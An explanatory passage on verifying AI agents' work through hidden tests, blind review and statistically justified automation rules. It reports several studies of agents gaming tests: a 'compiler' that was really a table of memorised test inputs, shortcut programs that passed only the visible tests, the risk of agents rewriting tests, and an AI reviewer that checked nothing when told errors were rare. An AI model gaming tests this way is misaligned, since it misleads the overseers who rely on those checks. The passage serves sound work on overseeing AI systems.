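An agent that can see the tests can write code that works only for those tests. In one SpecBench programming task, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. Hidden tests with new inputs expose this immediately. On the largest programs, Zhao and colleagues found gaps of up to 100 percentage points between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests, so a program could pass every visible test and no hidden one.

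Keeping tests out of an agent's reach also stops it from rewriting them, a risk McCarthy mentions when explaining StrongDM's hidden scenarios. Willison compares the arrangement to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but very effective.

Hidden tests work less well if they resemble the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 programming problems and held back up to ten of each problem's tests, chosen at random. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote seven programs that passed the visible tests with a shortcut instead of a general solution. The hidden tests caught four of them. The other three got through because the whole test suite was weak, so a random sample of it had the same gaps. The hidden tests also flagged two honest attempts that had failed on an unusual input or run too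 slowly. An AI judge that read the code did better, and combining it with the hidden tests helped very little. SpecBench's hidden tests, by contrast, combined features, so they could catch different kinds of faults.

Hiding tests also has a drawback, because honest programmers use tests to avoid breaking things. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests for the same program. Leaving the tests from earlier requests in view raised scores by four to five percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The agents could use these tests to see when a change damaged existing features, and to learn names and conventions that they would need to pass later tests. A sensible compromise is to show the agent the tests for features that already work and hide some of the tests for the new feature. If a team keeps telling the agent which hidden tests it failed, the agent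 can learn to pass those as well, and they stop being useful.

### Withholding the test result from the reader

Withholding the test result guards the reader against automation bias and helps to keep the two checks' errors separate.

An explanation that comes with the work can lead a checker into the author's mistake, as *PaperAnchor* shows. Its writing agents attached to each number a recipe for calculating it from the raw files. Some recipes calculated a similar but wrong quantity, such as an average over all the cases when the sentence was about only some of them. An auditor who could read the recipes reported 40 errors. A second audit, done without seeing the first one's verdicts, disagreed with 17 of them, and in about ten of these the first auditor had followed a misleading recipe.

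Being told that errors are rare can also stop a reviewer from looking at all. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked company accounts for planted errors and knew how common they were. In 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine lines or none, and it switched from none to all at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. This was close to the cheapest policy under the costs it had been given. The experiment doesn't show that people behave this way. But a team that uses an AI reviewer should be careful about telling it that the work has already passed, because a reviewer that underestimates the error rate could check nothing.

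Blind reading takes extra time, since the reader may rediscover faults that a machine has already found. It also deprives the reader of useful leads. DeepFact's experts became much more accurate once they could see the AI's objections. A reader can form an independent judgment and still use the test results by writing down a verdict before seeing them. The team also has to include some work that failed its tests, because a reader who receives only work that passed knows the result without being told.

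### How many expert judgements a small margin takes

All these arrangements leave some work that no person reads, and the team has to decide when that is safe. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, calculated how much expert effort that decision takes. In their main experiment, one AI model answered questions about companies' financial reports. A second model scored each answer and returned low-scoring ones with comments, for up to ten attempts. Errors were acceptable in at most 5% of the answers released without a human reading them.

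Releasing an answer after the second model gave five scores in a row of at least 0.95 automated 77% of the questions, but 5.7% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring three perfect scores in a row eliminated the errors but automated only 1.3% of the questions.

Cho and Sun instead used experts' judgements to decide which release rules were safe. Each rule set a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. The method approves a rule only if its answers contain so few errors that this would be unlikely if the true error rate were 5% or more. It adjusts for the number of rules tested, so that the chance of approving any unsafe rule is at most 10%. With 1,000 judgements, the company could automate 2.5% of questions on average, and with 5,000 it could automate 24%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong in both cases.

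Nearly all the automation came from a single rule, which handled 25% of questions by releasing an answer as soon as it got one perfect score. The method approved this rule in three of 30 trials with 1,000 judgements, and in 29 of 30 with 5,000. The rule had been safe all along and the AI had not improved, but the extra judgements provided the evidence needed to approve the rule.

Much of that effort was due to testing several rules at once. The looser rules released far more answers, so at most about 13% of the experts' judgements were of answers the strict rule would have released. A company that had committed to the strict rule in advance would have needed only about 150 judgements of answers released under that rule for a roughly 90% chance of approval.

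A rule that only just meets the standard is much harder to approve. If the true error rate is near *α*, an estimate from *n* judgements is typically off by about

√(*α*(1 − *α*)/*n*).

For an error rate near a limit of 10%, the standard error of the estimate is about 3 percentage points with 100 judgements and 0.3 points with 10,000. The estimate must be precise enough to distinguish the true rate from the limit, so halving the margin between them takes about four times as many judgements. In Cho and Sun's simulations, a system with a 5% error rate needed 600 judgements to show reliably that it met a 10% limit, while one with a 9% error rate needed 16,300. They also prove that no method of choosing what to judge can improve on this inverse-square relationship.

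A company whose AI is just inside its limit may therefore spend less by improving the AI than by collecting the evidence. The evidence also stops being valid when the company replaces either model, because the guarantee assumes that both stay the same. The guarantee also assumes that the experts' judgements are correct. The financial study used a corrected answer key instead of working experts. Real experts miss faults, which would make a rule look safer than it is.

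### Which check should carry more weight

The more completely someone can specify the goal, the more weight the formal criterion should carry. If the goal is only to know whether a theorem is true, and people have vetted the formal statement, a proof checker's result should override a mathematician's sense that the proof is strange. But nobody can fully specify a pleasant and honest chatbot, so it made sense for OpenAI to decide, after the GPT-4o update, that testers' impressions could block a launch. Most software falls between these cases. For example, tests can show whether a customer list is sorted correctly, while a person judges whether the sales staff needed it sorted by region.

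How much human reading is worthwhile depends on how much damage a false pass does. In the first example, reading 690 pieces at five minutes each takes 57.5 hours. If it takes an hour to redo each of the 57 good pieces that the reader wrongly rejects, the total is 114.5 hours. That time stops 72 bad pieces, at about 95 minutes each. The reader is worth having if a bad piece does more than 95 minutes' worth of damage on average, which is likely for a payment system and unlikely for a throwaway chart.

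When a false pass does little harm and missing a good idea does a lot, the team can accept anything that either check accepts. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, this keeps 597 of the 600 good pieces, along with 232 bad ones. That would be a poor way to release software, but it is reasonable for choosing designs for a quick laboratory test, where an expert might wrongly reject the best one because it looks odd.

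Human reading adds to formal checks only if the reader can tell good work from bad. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the amount of code that goes through human approval doesn't show how deep the reviews go or whether they ever change a verdict. A team can check a reader's judgment by planting faults that its tests don't cover and counting how many the reader catches. If the reader rejects the faulty pieces no more often than the sound ones, their approval adds nothing to the test results. The team would do better to find another reader, or to ask this one about something they do know, such as what the software is for.
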